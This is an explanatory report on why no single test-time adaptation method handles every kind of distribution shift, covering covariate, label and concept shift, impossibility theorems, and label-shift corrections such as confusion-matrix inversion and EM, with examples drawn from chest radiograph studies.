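# Why no single test-time adaptation method covers every kind of distribution shift

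## What is test-time adaptation, and in what ways can the data shift?

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a trained model, or correct its outputs, while the model is in use. The only new data available are the incoming inputs, without the right answers. The aim is to recover the accuracy that a model often loses under distribution shift, when those inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. Work on the subject grew quickly after 2020, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers.

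Hospitals are a well-documented example of the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest radiographs and tested them across three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. A network trained on pooled films from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new films from those two sites and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The drop is statistically significant, but the Indiana figure is rough (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the films there were positive. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found a drop even within one institution, where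 a COVID-19 classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two datasets.

The sites differed in several ways at once. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports was also more liberal, counting a film as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility.

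A network could also correctly identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH films, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token is a *spurious attribute*, an input property, written z, whose association with the label may change from one place to another. It has no bearing on the lungs, yet ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With equal prevalence at both sites, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

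They did not try to adapt their networks. An engineer in Indiana who wanted to could choose among several repairs, such as lowering every predicted probability because the disease is rarer there, or rescaling the images because the scanners differ. Each is right for one kind of change and can do damage under another. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) states that no one adaptation method can work under every form of distribution shift. It cites Veitch and colleagues (2021) and Kaur and colleagues (2022) as having shown this, but both papers study constraints that a developer imposes during training, so extending their results to adaptation during use is an inference.

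### What an adaptation rule receives and returns

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, write an adaptation rule as a map. It takes a trained model f and a batch of n unlabelled target inputs, and it returns the predictor f′ that will actually be used:

(f, x₁, …, xₙ) → f′

The permitted rules include one that ignores the batch and leaves f unchanged. This option matters because the wrong update can make a strong model worse, so any other rule is worth using only if it performs better than no update.

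Methods differ in what else they receive. According to Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, some keep labelled training data during use. Others draw on unlabelled training inputs, for instance to store summary statistics of the model's internal features, and many have only the model. The target inputs also come in different amounts. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish a single batch, a stream in which the method processes each batch once, and a complete target dataset that it can process repeatedly. In a stream, changes made to the rule on earlier batches carry over to later ones, so the order of arrival can affect f′.

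A test-time adaptation method may update all of the network's weights, or only the values in a small part of it, such as the normalisation layers that rescale its internal signals. Some methods leave the network unchanged and alter the input, and others reweight the output probabilities.

Techniques related to test-time adaptation differ mainly in the data they need. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) compares these requirements for most of the cases below.

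| Setting | Source data used | Target data used | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation (training for robustness) | Inputs and labels | None | During training |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs and labels | Unlabelled inputs | During training |
| Fine-tuning on the target | None beyond the trained model | Inputs and labels | After training |
| Test-time training | Inputs and labels, with an added self-supervised task | Unlabelled inputs | During training and use |
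| Fully test-time adaptation | None beyond the trained model | Unlabelled inputs | During use |

A developer who trains for robustness has to guess in advance what will vary and cannot react to what the model later encounters. Fine-tuning uses labelled data from the new setting. If a radiologist in Indiana labelled a few hundred local films, those labels would give direct evidence of how images and diagnoses go together there, including any difference in labelling habits. Test-time adaptation has only the unlabelled films, which give no such direct evidence. The surveys disagree about whether test-time adaptation includes repeated passes over a whole target dataset. Liang and colleagues include them, while Xiao and Snoek treat that as a separate problem, source-free domain adaptation. The disagreement matters little here, since neither setting supplies target labels.

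### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the input and y for the label. Write p_s(x, y) for the source distribution, which produced the labelled training data, and p_t(x, y) for the target distribution, which the model meets in use. Any joint distribution of x and y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

For the radiographs, p(x) describes how common different images are, and p(y|x) gives the chance of pneumonia for a given image. In the other factorisation, p(y) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and p(x|y) describes what images with and without it look like. Kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change and which stay fixed, and a statement of this is called a *shift structure*.

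In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose a model predicts ice on a road from temperature and humidity. A harsh winter brings more cold days, but the chance of ice at a given temperature and humidity stays the same.

In **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Influenza becomes more common in winter while its symptoms stay the same. Here p(y|x) changes as well, because a fever is stronger evidence of influenza when influenza is common, but Bayes' rule gives the exact form of the change:

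p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) w(y) / Σ p_s(y′|x) w(y′), where w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y)

The sum runs over all possible labels y′. If a film's appearance is ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without, the probability of pneumonia given that film is about 84% at Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2% and about 9% at Indiana's 1.0%. The calculation needs only the old probabilities and the two prevalences, but a method without target labels still has to estimate the new prevalence.

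In **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and labels changes, which alters both p(y|x) and p(x|y). If a parcel company lowers its size limit, for example, some standard parcels become oversize. Their labels change, and so does the typical size of an "oversize" parcel. Mount Sinai's more liberal labelling is a shift of this kind. Xiao and Snoek use the term more narrowly, for cases where p(x) stays fixed, and reserve "conditional shift" for cases where p(y) stays fixed and p(x|y) changes. The broader sense is more convenient here because it covers every case where both conditionals change.

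Medical researchers often name shifts by their origin instead. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* lists population shift (different cohorts), acquisition shift (different sites or scanners) and annotation shift (different annotators). These names do not show which conditional stays fixed. In a one-dimensional model that Jhawar and Wang analyse, the readings for two equally common classes cluster around −μ and +μ. A shift then adds δ to every reading, which moves the point where the two classes are equally likely from 0 to δ. If δ is positive, a reading between 0 and δ used to indicate the positive class and now indicates the negative one. Both conditionals have changed, even though the labels have not.

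Niu and colleagues still count sensor changes as covariate shift, which is defensible when old and new inputs almost never coincide. A foggy photograph and a clear one are different values of x, and a single labelling rule can cover both. Sensor changes don't qualify as covariate shift when the input is a single brightness reading, because the old and new ranges overlap. Real shifts also often combine several kinds, as Niu and colleagues point out, and the move from Mount Sinai to Indiana clearly did.

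### Reading a causal graph

Which part of the distribution stays fixed depends on how the data came about, which a causal graph can show compactly. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take different values would change the likelihood of B, with everything else held constant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain the basic patterns with sunlight and skin in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Sunlight damages skin cells and raises vitamin D levels, so people with more skin damage tend to have more vitamin D even though neither affects the other. This is *confounding* by a *common cause*, and the association disappears among people with the same sun exposure.

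Genetic predisposition also contributes to skin damage, which makes damage a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Sunlight and predisposition may be unrelated in the whole population, but among people with damaged skin, those who avoided the sun are more likely to carry the predisposition. Looking only at cases that share a value of some variable is called conditioning on that variable, and conditioning on a collider creates a new association.

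*Selection* can do the same thing unintentionally. It occurs when a case's chance of entering the dataset depends on the variables under study. Suppose pneumonia and hip fractures each affect 10% of a population, independently, and a hospital admits exactly those people who have at least one of them. All admitted patients without a fracture have pneumonia, compared with 10% of those with a fracture. A model trained on these patients would learn that the absence of a fracture strongly predicts pneumonia, which is false in the population as a whole.

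We can use a graph to check whether two variables are independent by tracing every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Conditioning on a common cause, or on an intermediate step in a chain of arrows, closes the path through it. A collider closes its path by default, but conditioning on the collider or one of its effects can open it. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given the variables we conditioned on. An open path means only that they may be associated.

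Sun and colleagues use a graph that suits the hospital case. A hidden variable u, such as the hospital, has arrows to the label y and the spurious attribute z, and y and z each have an arrow to the image x. The two sites differ in the distribution of u. The path from y through u to z is open, which is why the metal token predicts pneumonia. Conditioning on both y and z closes every path from u to x, so p(x|y, z) is the same at both sites. Conditioning on y alone leaves the path through z open, so p(x|y) can change. p(y|x) can also change, because u affects y directly. Sun and colleagues observe that neither covariate shift nor label shift therefore describes x and y, but label shift holds if one treats the pair (y, z) as the label.

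### Causal and anti-causal prediction

A prediction task is *causal* when the input causes the label and *anti-causal* when the label causes the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give handwritten digits as an anti-causal example, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Outlining a tumour on a scan is causal, because the annotator works from the image. To tell the two apart, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. The same photograph of a skin lesion can belong to either kind of task, because editing it would not affect a biopsy result but could well change a doctor's visual verdict of "suspicious".

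Causal direction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues explicitly assume, the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. If x causes y, a change in p(x) is no reason to expect a change in p(y|x), so covariate shift is the natural guess. If y causes x, p(x|y) should stay stable when p(y) changes, which points to label shift. Liang and colleagues go further and describe the two shifts by their causal directions. This is too strong, because a new annotator can alter p(y|x) even when x causes y, and a new scanner can alter p(x|y) even when y causes x. Schölkopf and colleagues set hidden common causes aside in their main analysis, but note earlier work by Storkey on cases in which a common cause, or selection on a common effect, changes both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism.

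For the chest radiographs, even the causal direction is debatable. The labels at all three hospital systems came from radiologists' written reports. A report is partly a reading of the image, which would make the task causal, but Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results, and that an expert's label can be a close proxy for the disease itself. They accept that there may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which assumption they make. For the film that indicated an 84% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, the correct probability in Indiana is still 84% if the move is a covariate shift, but about 9% if it is a label shift.

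## Why do unlabelled test inputs not settle the right predictions?

The Indiana engineer cannot find out which of these two probabilities is correct by collecting more unlabelled films. The obstacle applies to any prediction task, and it remains even with unlimited data and computing power. The argument has four steps:

1. At best, an adaptation rule has perfect knowledge of the source distribution p_s(x, y) and of the target inputs p_t(x).
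2. The right predictions depend on p_t(y|x). Knowing p_t(x) places no restriction on it, so many versions of p_t(y|x) fit the same knowledge.
3. The rule receives the same information whichever version is true, so it returns the same predictor f′ for all of them.
4. If two versions call for different labels on some inputs, f′ falls short of the best predictor in at least one.

### Three worlds with the same inputs

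Suppose an input is either a or b, and a label is either 0 or 1. In the source data the two labels are equally common, p_s(a|1) = 0.8 and p_s(a|0) = 0.2, so p_s(1|a) = 0.8 and p_s(1|b) = 0.2. The best predictor for the source data, the "source rule", predicts 1 for a and 0 for b, and is wrong 20% of the time. In the target data, a makes up 74% of the inputs instead of 50%. At least three different target distributions would produce that figure.

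Under covariate shift, a has become more common but p(y|x) has stayed the same. Under label shift, p(x|y) has stayed the same but the share of label 1 has changed to q. The share of a is then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which equals 0.74 only if q = 0.9. Under concept shift, the association between inputs and labels has reversed, so a now usually has label 0 and b usually has label 1.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
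|---|---|---|---|
| p_t(1\|a) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| p_t(1\|b) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Error of the source rule (a is 1, b is 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Error of "always 1" | 0.356 | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| Error of the reversed rule (a is 0, b is 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The source rule is best under covariate shift, "always 1" under label shift, and the reversed rule under concept shift. "Always 1" works best under label shift because label 1 has become so common that even a b probably has that label. An adaptation method that switches from the source rule to "always 1" halves the error under label shift but raises it from 20% to 35.6% under covariate shift.

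More unlabelled inputs would only make the 74% estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 independent inputs and about 0.4 with 10,000. But the expected share is exactly 74% in all three worlds, so the extra precision does not help tell them apart.

Hedging does not help much either. The covariate-shift and concept-shift worlds assign opposite label probabilities to every input, so any predictor's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1. Every predictor, even one that answers partly at random, is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them. A coin flip has a 50% error rate in both, but its predictions are useless.

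Unlabelled inputs still carry some information. If a had made up 90% of the target, label shift alone could not explain it, because no mixture of the two classes contains more than 80% a. The ambiguity that remains is not always harmful. If an input had a 60% chance of label 1 in one possible world and a 90% chance in another, 1 would be the better prediction in both. Ambiguity causes problems for adaptation when the more likely label differs between the worlds that remain possible.

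### Estimating accuracy meets the same obstacle

Adapting the model in several ways and keeping the version with the highest estimated target accuracy also requires assumptions about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when a classifier's target accuracy can be determined from perfect knowledge of p_s(x, y) and p_t(x). Its Proposition 1 is that, absent further assumptions, this accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_t(y|x) is. Any assumptions about the shift must therefore be strong enough to leave only one possible p_t(y|x).

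One direction of the proof is immediate. If only one p_t(y|x) is possible, the error of any classifier follows by averaging over the known inputs. For the other direction, suppose that two versions, p_t(y|x) and p′_t(y|x), are both possible and the label is binary. Construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever p_t(1|x) is the larger of the two and 1 wherever it is the smaller. On every input where the versions differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p_t than under p′_t. The total gap is

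∫ |p_t(1|x) − p′_t(1|x)| p_t(x) dx

which is greater than zero if the versions differ on inputs that actually occur. An estimator sees the same information in both cases and returns one number, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Taking label shift as p_t and covariate shift as p′_t in the example, the constructed classifier is "always 0". Its errors are 0.90 and 0.644, and the gap is 0.256.

Garg and colleagues conclude as a corollary that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift, "absent assumptions on the classifier". They include this condition because their proof uses a classifier chosen to expose the difference, and other classifiers may not expose it. For example, the source rule in the table has an error of 0.20 under both covariate shift and label shift, so an estimator that always returned 0.20 would be right for that rule under those two shifts. It would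 be wrong under the concept shift, where the error is 0.80.

Their own illustration replaces a and b with two bell curves. Class 0 produces inputs from the curve φ₁ and class 1 from φ₂. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source, and the target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves with a share β from φ₁. If E₁ is a classifier's error under covariate shift and E₂ its error under label shift, then

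E₁ − E₂ = (α − β) [ ∫ φ₁φ₂/p_s over inputs where f answers 1 − ∫ φ₁φ₂/p_s over inputs where f answers 0 ]

The difference is zero for some classifiers, including the best source classifier when α is one half, because the two integrals cancel. Garg and colleagues conclude that it is never zero, but the last step of their derivation has a sign error, which is corrected in the formula above. Their corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, and "always 1" is such a classifier whenever α and β are unequal.

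Garg and colleagues also describe estimating accuracy as being as hard as finding the best predictor, which is slightly too strong for plain classification error. If an input has a 60% chance of label 1 in one possible world and a 90% chance in another, the best prediction is label 1 in both, but its accuracy differs. It is therefore sometimes possible to identify the best prediction without knowing how often it will be right. The accuracies do matter, however, when the engineer compares several adapted models. Jhawar and Wang address whether unlabelled evidence can guide that choice, which this report discusses later.

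### Which assumptions are enough for a guarantee?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked what a guarantee of success would require. Their learner receives a labelled sample from the source and an unlabelled sample from the target, and returns a predictor. Test-time adaptation fits this description because it trains a model on the first sample and adapts it on the second, so their negative results apply to it too. These results support Sun and colleagues' claim more directly than the papers by Veitch and Kaur do.

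Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions. The first is covariate shift. The second is a small *divergence* between source and target inputs, relative to a class H of predictors. To calculate it, take every region on which some pair of predictors in H disagrees, find the region whose probability differs most between source and target, and double that difference. The third is a small *joint error* λ, which means that some single predictor in H does well in both places:

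λ = min over h in H of [ err_s(h) + err_t(h) ]

Covariate shift with a small joint error does not suffice for a guarantee, and neither does covariate shift with a small divergence. A small divergence together with a small joint error does suffice, because of a bound that Ben-David and other colleagues had proved in 2006:

|err_t(h) − err_s(h)| ≤ λ + divergence

When both terms are small, a predictor that does well on the source also does well on the target, and covariate shift adds nothing.

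Adaptation can fail even when covariate shift holds and the divergence is small. The proof uses points on a line. Source inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step and all have label 0, while target inputs lie at even multiples. Every predictor in H is a threshold, which answers 1 below some point and 0 above it, so any two of them disagree on an interval. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points, which makes the divergence tiny. No input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift allows the target labels to be all 0 or all 1. Any predictor's errors under those two labellings add up to 1, as in the a-and-b example. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for any learner and any sample size, one of the labellings produces an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

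For the other failing pair, the construction puts the target inputs in a narrow region that has little probability under the source. For each labelling of that region, some threshold fits it and makes few mistakes on the source. The joint error is therefore small in both cases, and the learner still cannot tell the two labellings apart.

They also show that this ambiguity can make reweighting, a popular technique that gives more importance to source examples resembling the target, either help or hurt. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else, and all target inputs lie above 0.95. With plenty of data, ordinary training chooses a threshold at 0.85 and predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.95 and predicts 1 instead. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero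 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The training data and the target inputs are the same in both cases.

The one sufficient pair of assumptions is hard to use. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but λ depends on the target labels. In the a-and-b example, if H contains all four possible predictors, λ is 0.40 under both covariate shift and label shift, and 0.856 under concept shift. Assuming that λ is at most 0.40 would exclude the reversal, but the inputs cannot confirm this assumption, and covariate shift and label shift would both remain possible. The bound would also guarantee almost nothing, because the divergence is 0.48 and the error could therefore change by up to 0.88.

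A method can need a great deal of data even when its assumption is correct. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also found that in some settings most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so these inputs can provably help once an assumption connects them to the labels.

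### When the inputs do determine the answer

*Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2022) examines one such assumption. The assumption is that an invertible map T converts each target input into a source input with the same label probabilities, as if the target were the source seen through a different camera. Anyone who knows T can convert a target input and apply the source model. The usual way to find T is to look for a map that makes the target inputs follow the source distribution. Gulrajani and Hashimoto call such a map *admissible*, and they call an admissible map *spurious* if it gets the labels wrong.

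Spurious maps arise from symmetry. If source and target inputs are both spread evenly around a circle, every rotation is admissible, and different rotations attach different labels to the same point. Suppose the linear maps T₁ and T₂ are both admissible, and let S = T₂T₁⁻¹. Applying S to the source inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so S is a symmetry of the source. If the source has no linear symmetry except the identity, then T₁ and T₂ are equal and the inputs determine the map.

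They then give conditions that rule symmetries out. For maps that only rotate or reflect, it is enough that the matrix of second moments has distinct eigenvalues, which excludes rotations, and that the data are lopsided along each of its eigenvectors, which excludes reflections. For general linear maps, the data first need rescaling so that they have equal spread in every direction. This erases the information in the second moments, so the conditions instead use the third moments, which measure skew.

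Third moments are hard to estimate reliably, so Gulrajani and Hashimoto also built a test called CERTIFY. It applies random rotations and reflections to part of a dataset and checks whether a mapping algorithm recovers them consistently. They ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after compressing each image to 32 numbers. With 70,000 images, CERTIFY could only guarantee that any two admissible maps send a point to places at most 0.56 apart. That bound is larger than the median distance from a digit to its nearest neighbour with a different label, which is 0.51. With a million images, most of them synthetic variations, the bound fell to 0.16. Ambiguity about linear maps is therefore small for this dataset, but the result does not cover the nonlinear maps that neural networks usually learn.

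The inputs identify T only if a label-preserving map exists. Suppose that a makes up 70% of the source inputs and 30% of the target inputs, and b makes up the rest. Exchanging a and b is then the only invertible map that aligns the two distributions, so assuming that the map preserves labels implies that a and b have swapped labels. Covariate shift fits the same inputs but implies the opposite, that a and b have kept their labels.

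Other researchers make different assumptions to address the same problem. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial disentanglement for domain adaptation*, accept that the target's joint distribution is not identifiable in general, and assume that causal mechanisms change as little as possible between domains. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar principle for learning from several labelled sources. Its identifiability result depends on the changes between domains being low-dimensional.

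Making the source and target look alike does not remove the need for such an assumption. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that features with the same distribution in both domains do not always give correct estimates, even under favourable conditions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes an impossibility result for targets that extend beyond the source, where matching the inputs cannot supply labels the source never had.

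A model could also express its uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. For input b in the example, the set {0, 1} always contains the right label but gives the user no information. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that this loss of information is sometimes unavoidable. The proof compares two targets with identical inputs. In one, every input in a certain region belongs to class c, and in the other none does. A method that must include the right label often enough for every class has to include c in its sets for that region, even though c is never correct there in the second target.

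Adapting to a stream of inputs brings further difficulties. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) analyses limits that come from the shift itself, from dependence between successive inputs, and from the imperfect signals that methods use in place of labels.

### Are these only worst cases?

The constructions above can look contrived, because few real datasets have source and target points interleaved along a line, and a complete reversal of an association, as in the third world, is extreme. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) object that the theory of distribution shift has consistently focused on the worst case, while many large models seem to handle data quite unlike their training data easily. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

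Garg and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for the objection, because they proved that no accuracy estimator always works but also built one that often does. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. It then predicts that target accuracy equals the share of target examples above the same threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across shifts that included blurred and noisy images, newly collected versions of old datasets and satellite photographs from later years.

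The theorems establish that every method fails somewhere, but the objection is right that they don't show how often engineers meet the shifts in question. The claim that natural shifts are easier to handle is still an assumption about the shift, and it needs support. Many of Garg and colleagues' tests add blur, noise or similar corruption to existing images and keep the original labels, so success on them is evidence about shifts that leave the labels unchanged. Their accuracy estimator still made large errors when the target contained subpopulations absent from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a familiar category. In a simplified model, they prove that the estimator works when only the strength of a spurious association changes, and show that it overestimates accuracy when the useful feature takes a narrower range of values.

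Calling a shift "natural" also does not narrow it to one structure. Covariate shift and label shift are both ordinary, but they required different predictors in the first two columns of the table.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replaced the worst case with an explicit assumption. They assume that the developer has a list of representations of the data, at least one of which keeps the information needed to classify the source, places every target input near some source input, and gives nearby source and target inputs the same best label. Labelled source data can test the first property and unlabelled target data can test the second, but only target labels can test the third. They prove that unlabelled target data are sufficient for learning if every representation that passes the first two tests also has the third property. If even one lacks it, every learner fails on some labelling of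 the target that agrees with the source and satisfies the assumption. In their example, the data can be projected onto either of two axes. Both projections pass the first two tests but lead to competing labels for the target, and it takes a few target labels to show which is right.

A more moderate position is to assign probabilities to the possible shifts and choose the predictor with the lowest expected error. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) formalises this approach by representing the learner's knowledge as a probability distribution over problems. In the a-and-b example, suppose an engineer gives a complete reversal a probability of only 5%. If covariate shift gets 60% and label shift 35%, the source rule has an expected error of 23%, against 28% for "always 1". If covariate shift gets 30% and label shift 65%, the source rule stays at 23% and "always 1" falls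 to about 20%. So even with the extreme case nearly ruled out, the best choice still depends on the relative probabilities of two ordinary kinds of shift. Unlabelled inputs cannot change those probabilities, because any batch is equally likely under all three shifts.

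## What does each kind of shift allow a method to do?

If the engineer knows what kind of shift has occurred, the same batch of unlabelled inputs has a definite use, but that use differs between covariate, label and concept shift.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, p_t(y|x) equals p_s(y|x), so the best predictor for the source is also the best for the target on every input that occurs in both. In the two-input example, the source rule remains best no matter how common input a becomes. A model that already matches p_s(y|x) everywhere gains nothing from adaptation.

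Real models do not match p_s(y|x) everywhere. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a predictor may still need to change under covariate shift, because a model trained on finite data may fit well where source inputs are common and badly where target inputs fall. A model can also be *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces p_s(y|x). Training then has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and the best trade-off depends on how common each input is.

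*Importance weighting*, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, moves this compromise towards the target. If ℓ is the loss on a single example, the expected target loss of a predictor f equals a weighted average over the source:

E_t[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_s[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

The equation holds because p(y|x) is the same on both sides, so only the frequency of each x needs correcting. A developer multiplies the loss on each labelled source example by w(x) and trains as usual. In the example, input a has weight 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 and input b has weight 0.52. The weighted source error of "always 1" is 0.5 × 1.48 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.356, which equals its target error under covariate shift.

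The weights matter only if the model is restricted, because a model that can treat a and b separately learns the source rule with or without them. Suppose instead that the model must give the same answer for every input. Without weights, "always 0" and "always 1" tie at 50% error. Weighting changes their errors to 64.4% and 35.6%, so training picks "always 1".

Importance weighting requires labelled source examples, which fully test-time methods do not have. It also requires the source to cover the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* states this condition as p_s(x) ≥ ε > 0 wherever target inputs occur. When ε is small, the weighted estimates vary widely from sample to sample. If half the target inputs come from a region that contains only 1% of the source, each source example there has a weight of 50. In a training set of 1,000, about ten examples then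 carry half the total weight, and a few unusual labels among them could change the model. Overlap is also less likely for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

When source and target inputs don't overlap, assuming covariate shift may not be enough to determine the target labels, as Ben-David and colleagues' interleaved points showed. *Support and Invertibility* gives an example in which inputs are points in a square and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points lie only in the other two. Predicting 1 in the upper half and predicting 1 in the left half both fit the source perfectly. On the target, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong, but a learner can't tell which is which from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues,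 2020) lists five impossibility or hardness results for learners with unlabelled target data, and all five assume covariate shift, among other conditions.

According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of test-time adaptation methods focus on covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the ideal predictor does not change, so any improvement in accuracy must come from correcting a poor fit.

### Label shift

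Label shift does change the ideal predictor. The correction formula introduced with the influenza example follows from applying Bayes' rule twice, with the assumption p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y) in between:

p_t(y|x) = p_t(x|y) p_t(y) / p_t(x)

= p_s(x|y) p_t(y) / p_t(x)

= p_s(y|x) × [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] × [p_s(x) / p_t(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

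p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) p_t(y) / p_s(y)

Label shift suits test-time adaptation because the developer only has to reweight the model's outputs. Sun and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't need to model what inputs from each class look like. The only unknown is p_t(y), the prevalence of each label in the target data.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) estimate the new class proportions from the model's known error rates. They imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. The prevalence need not be 5%, because some flags are false alarms and the model misses some cases. But if p(x|y) has not changed, the model still flags the same fraction of sick patients and the same fraction of healthy patients as before. Labelled source data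 supply both rates. Suppose they are 60% for sick patients and 0.04% for healthy ones, which would give a flag rate of 0.1% in August. A flag rate of 5% in January then implies a prevalence of about 8.3%.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each predicted label ŷ:

p_t(ŷ) = Σ p_s(ŷ|y) p_t(y)

The sum is over the true labels y. The rates p_s(ŷ|y) form a *confusion matrix*, and inverting it gives the target prevalences. In the two-input example, the source rule predicts 1 exactly when the input is a, so this is the same equation that earlier gave q = 0.9 as the share of label 1.

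Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, that every class in the target also appears in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or overconfident, since the matrix accounts for its mistakes, but it must distinguish the classes. With two classes, the calculation divides by the difference between the two flag rates. In the example, that difference is 0.6, so with 100 inputs, a standard error of 4.4 percentage points in the share of a becomes 7.3 points in q. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the error in q would be 44 points, and if they were equal, every value of q would fit.

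*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. It starts with the source prevalence and repeats two steps:

1. Apply the correction formula to every target input, using the current estimate of p_t(y).
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the batch, and take the result as the new estimate.

The first average in the example is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Later rounds move towards 0.9:

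| Round | Estimated share of label 1 | Corrected p(1\|a) | Corrected p(1\|b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The prediction for b changes from 0 to 1 only in the fourth round, so stopping after three would not have improved accuracy.

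EM searches for the prevalence that makes the observed inputs most likely. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that this likelihood is concave and bounded, so EM cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Sun and colleagues note that, under weak conditions, the solution is also unique if the inputs help distinguish the labels.

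EM needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the source inputs to which the model gives an 80% chance of label 1 should have that label. Suppose an overconfident model outputs 95% for a and 5% for b instead of 80% and 20%. EM then converges to 0.767 instead of 0.9, and the prediction for b never changes. The confusion-matrix method still finds 0.9, because the model's predicted labels are the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. With good calibration, the matrix methods generally did no better than EM. Temperature scaling, a common calibration technique, divides all of a model's scores by one constant. Adding a separate offset for each class worked better.

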